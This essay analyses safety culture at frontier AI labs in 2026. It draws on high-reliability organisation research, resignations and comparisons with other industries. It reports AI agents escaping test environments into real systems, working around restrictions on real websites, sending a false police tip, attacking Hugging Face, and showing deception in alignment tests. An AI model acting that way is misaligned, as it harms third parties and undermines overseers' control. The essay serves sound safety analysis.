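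Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The accident investigation board found that managers had been under pressure to meet a space station deadline, and that the programme funded the safety staff who were supposed to check it.

The number of incidents a lab reports is a poor measure of its safety culture. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found that hospital nursing teams with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. If one ward makes 20 mistakes and reports 16, while another makes 40 and reports 8, the safer ward will have twice as many reports. Similarly, a lab that discloses many incidents may be more careless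 than its rivals, or it may be more willing to report them.

### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations that run dangerous technology have so few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a company that ran a nuclear plant. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that the carriers' strict hierarchy loosened when the work became dangerous, and decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Crews trained constantly, partly because sailors kept moving on to other posts.

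Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later added that such organisations treat small failures as signs of a larger weakness and distrust simple explanations. In a lab, this would mean investigating almost as seriously when a test agent gets around a minor restriction as when one does real damage.

The Berkeley group chose to study organisations that already had good safety records, so it couldn't tell whether accident-prone organisations had the same habits. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where one failure quickly leads to another. An AI agent with access to many other programs fits that description rather well. If Perrow is right, good habits can make accidents rarer but can't make such a system safe enough to run without other protection.

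### Can a lab borrow a culture?

David Manheim argues in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that safety culture will determine whether many other measures work. Audits and standards help people at a company act on their concern for safety, but turn into box-ticking if people there don't care about it.

Manheim also gives reasons why a safety culture may be hard to build in AI. A safety culture usually depends on agreement about the risks, which the AI field lacks. People pay more attention to dangers they meet often or that could hurt them personally, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. Older industries maintain their safety cultures through routines such as checklists and drills, which are hard to write for a danger nobody has met. AI developers also took many of their habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their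 work, and from startups, which prioritize speed. Manheim suggests partly replacing the routines with risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The objection that labs have nothing to practise on is weaker than it was in 2023. Labs now run agents all the time, and those agents sometimes break out of their test environments or work around restrictions. Staff can review these incidents every week, much as airlines review near misses.

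Competition is a bigger obstacle. The navy and air traffic control had no commercial rivals. An aircraft carrier's captain who suspends flights in peacetime loses some training time, while a lab that suspends a training run may lose customers. Airlines compete hard and still have an excellent safety record, but they all have to meet the same maintenance rules, so none can gain much by openly skipping the work. A lab can copy the navy's habits fairly easily, but it can't create common rules by itself.

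### How the labs did in 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve its GPT-6.1 Astra model is the best evidence in the labs' favour. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so the decision must have involved some sacrifice.

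A launch decision is a planned checkpoint, though, where people expect questions about safety. It doesn't show that a junior engineer could halt a training run at night and keep the team's respect. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news. It may have fixed the problem in that time, or it may have soon gone back to putting the schedule first.

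Both companies also paused some work over the summer. Within roughly a week of each other, they had disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that they also took steps to pause training. But OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, so its pause was either short or partial.

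Anthropic did fairly well at acting on reports. It disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This dealt with a whole class of incidents, whereas Uber and Cruise had mostly fixed the faults behind a particular crash. The suspension probably also made some of Anthropic's tests less realistic, which is a real drawback for a company that relies on them.

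Detection was much worse. In July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, October 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…*). A legal deadline for reporting wouldn't have prevented most of such a delay if it runs only from when the developer discovers the incident. The tip could have named an innocent person, and a detective could have believed it. People who study high-reliability organisations would treat the slow detection as a more important failure than the tip.

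There is little evidence on how the labs treat employees who report their own mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, and nothing in those reports shows that OpenAI punished anyone for raising a concern. Colleagues who don't know the details may still become more careful about what they write down.

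Staff have felt able to criticise the industry. In July, employees across the frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300. But signing a letter to the government alongside company leaders takes less courage than telling a manager to delay a launch.

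Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a lab's safety staff are independent of the launch schedule. OpenAI's safety leadership has changed often. By July 2026, the company had disbanded two teams that worked on long-term safety, the leader of the second had resigned, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Gizmodo reports that the safety teams then came under Mia Glaese, a vice-president who also led alignment, and that Jain became interim head of safety systems. Jain's role in the GPT-6.1 decision suggests that the safety staff had some influence, but the turnover in leadership makes it harder to develop the settled habits that make up a culture. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision on risk but also has to care about the launch.

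### Two resignations and a call to leave

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in early September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but described different cultures. He thought that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

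Two senior Anthropic employees did reply, speaking for themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning AI much more intelligent than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept the companies building AI.

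David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices.

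Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

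Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's long-term safety work, made a similar statement when he left the company in 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

A public resignation by itself is weak evidence about a lab's culture. Suppose a lab employs 200 safety staff, and each has a 0.5% chance of resigning in public protest in a given year if the culture is good, or 2% if it is bad. At least one protest will occur in 63% of years at the good lab and 98% at the bad one. Someone who thought the two cultures equally likely should be only 61% confident that the culture is bad after a year with a protest. A year without one would be much stronger evidence that the culture is good, as long as staff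 felt free to speak.

What the person says, and was in a position to see, matters more. Robinson wrote the launch reports, so he would have known whether the schedule left enough time for them. Coxon worked on training, so he knew how researchers talked about risk but is a less authoritative source on how incident reports were handled. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about what his colleagues thought. People who are content with a company's safety work also have little reason to publish essays about it.

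The agreement from Hubinger and Marks adds more than a third resignation would have, since they still worked at Anthropic and had something to lose. Senior staff could say publicly that the company had no plan for its hardest problem, which counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. On an aircraft carrier, though, speaking up can halt flight operations, and neither Hubinger nor Marks reported stopping anything.

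Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, wrote an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He accepts that lab staff have far more information and resources than the public, which is a real reason to stay, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough. He quotes Coxon on a mood of "almost resignation", in which people keep their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio has an interest in persuading readers, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit building what he hopes will be safer AI, and the letter invites them to join that kind of work.

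If many of them took his advice and left, the labs would lose the people most likely to stop a dangerous run or write an honest dissent. That could make the culture worse even if it slowed the labs down. Threatening to leave might do more than leaving, especially if hundreds of them did it together over a specific demand. It is a guess which effect would be larger, and the answer probably depends on whether the people who stay can ever overrule a launch date.

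### Which causes of non-adoption apply to the labs?

The labs' technical staff come largely from a research culture that rewards new results, and Robinson's remark that AI companies "don't know how" suggests that a lack of safety engineering knowledge is part of the problem. That should be the easiest part to fix. Labs can hire people who have worked on aircraft or reactors, and extra training seems most likely to help the staff who already work on safety.

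The release race explains more. Coxon, Robinson and Marks all described it, from different positions in two companies. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. At those values, a thorough safety programme would cost little compared with falling behind, so these companies can lack the time for one, but they can't lack the money the way a startup does.

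Divided responsibility is a weaker excuse for a lab than for a company that makes one component, because the same lab trains the model, tests it, builds the environment that confines it and decides when to release it. Teams within a lab can still each leave a task to the others. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Anthropic's own use of its model and ended up on someone else's website, and each team could easily have assumed that another was watching.

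Outside demand is growing but is still weak compared with that in medicine. Around the end of September, leaders of AI companies signed a non-binding pledge with President Trump to introduce more safety measures, according to Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*. The share sales could add some pressure, since both companies will have to describe their risks to investors, but lawyers can meet much of that disclosure requirement without any engineering changes.

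Labs differ from startups most in how dangerous they say their own product is. A founder may skip a hazard analysis because the product seems harmless, but many people at the labs believe theirs could kill everyone. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction over a decade is about 1% a year. American regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, so a fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the target would also have about a 1% chance a year of such an accident. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was one, and it killed nobody. Although Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that covers all AI, and nobody can check it the way engineers check a pump's failure rate, a nuclear company whose engineers gave the same odds of human extinction would not expect to keep operating.

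Concern on this scale hasn't led labs to adopt the nuclear industry's safety habits, and it may even discourage them from doing so. Someone who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and that a careless rival will build it anyway, has a reason to hurry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He has also supported both voluntary slowing and binding rules. The argument for hurrying has some merit, but every lab can use it at once, and none of the older industries had an equivalent.

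Frontier labs also get public scrutiny that a startup skipping its hazard analysis does not. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and the heads of the frontier companies were soon calling for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). But this attention seems to change what executives say faster than it changes how much time a safety team gets. Fortune counts at least five notable safety-related departures or mass statements from the labs since 2023, and Robinson's complaint in 2026 was similar to Leike's in 2024.

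### What might help, by analogy

No study has tested which measures improve the safety culture of a frontier lab, so what follows is inference from other industries.

Following medicine's example would mean giving an outside body the power to refuse approval. But medical review happens before sale, and the worst incidents of summer 2026 happened while the labs were testing their models internally, so a review just before release would have come too late. For frontier models, the review would have to happen before a risky training run or test, and medical device regulators have little experience with that.

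Experience with cars suggests that customers could do a good deal to improve safety without a new law. Large businesses could ask AI companies for a hazard analysis, much as carmakers ask their suppliers to follow ISO 26262. But carmakers want safe brakes for their own sake, while AI customers have less reason to insist on protection for third parties. Hugging Face, whose systems an OpenAI model attacked, and the Philadelphia police did not have to be customers to be affected.

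Self-driving cars also show the danger of waiting for an accident. Uber made its largest safety changes only after one of its cars had killed someone. The labs' warnings so far have come from much less harmful incidents. If the analogy holds, a lab will be most willing to change its structure in the months after such an incident, for example by ensuring that its safety staff don't report to anyone responsible for a launch.

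AI labs could share a confidential incident reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots, managed by an organization that can't punish the people who report. If one lab learns that its agents can escape a certain kind of test environment, the others should hear about it before they run the same test. Labs might hold back details that could help competitors or attackers, a concern pilots mostly don't have.

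Google's use of STPA on its own software is the closest analogy. A lab could apply the same method to its test environments and ask who would notice, and how soon, if any of the things an agent can do went wrong. A lab could also borrow from the carriers and count how often ordinary staff stop a run, and track what happens to them afterwards. If a company runs hundreds of risky experiments in a year and nobody stops one, its managers should find out whether nothing went wrong or staff were afraid to stop one.
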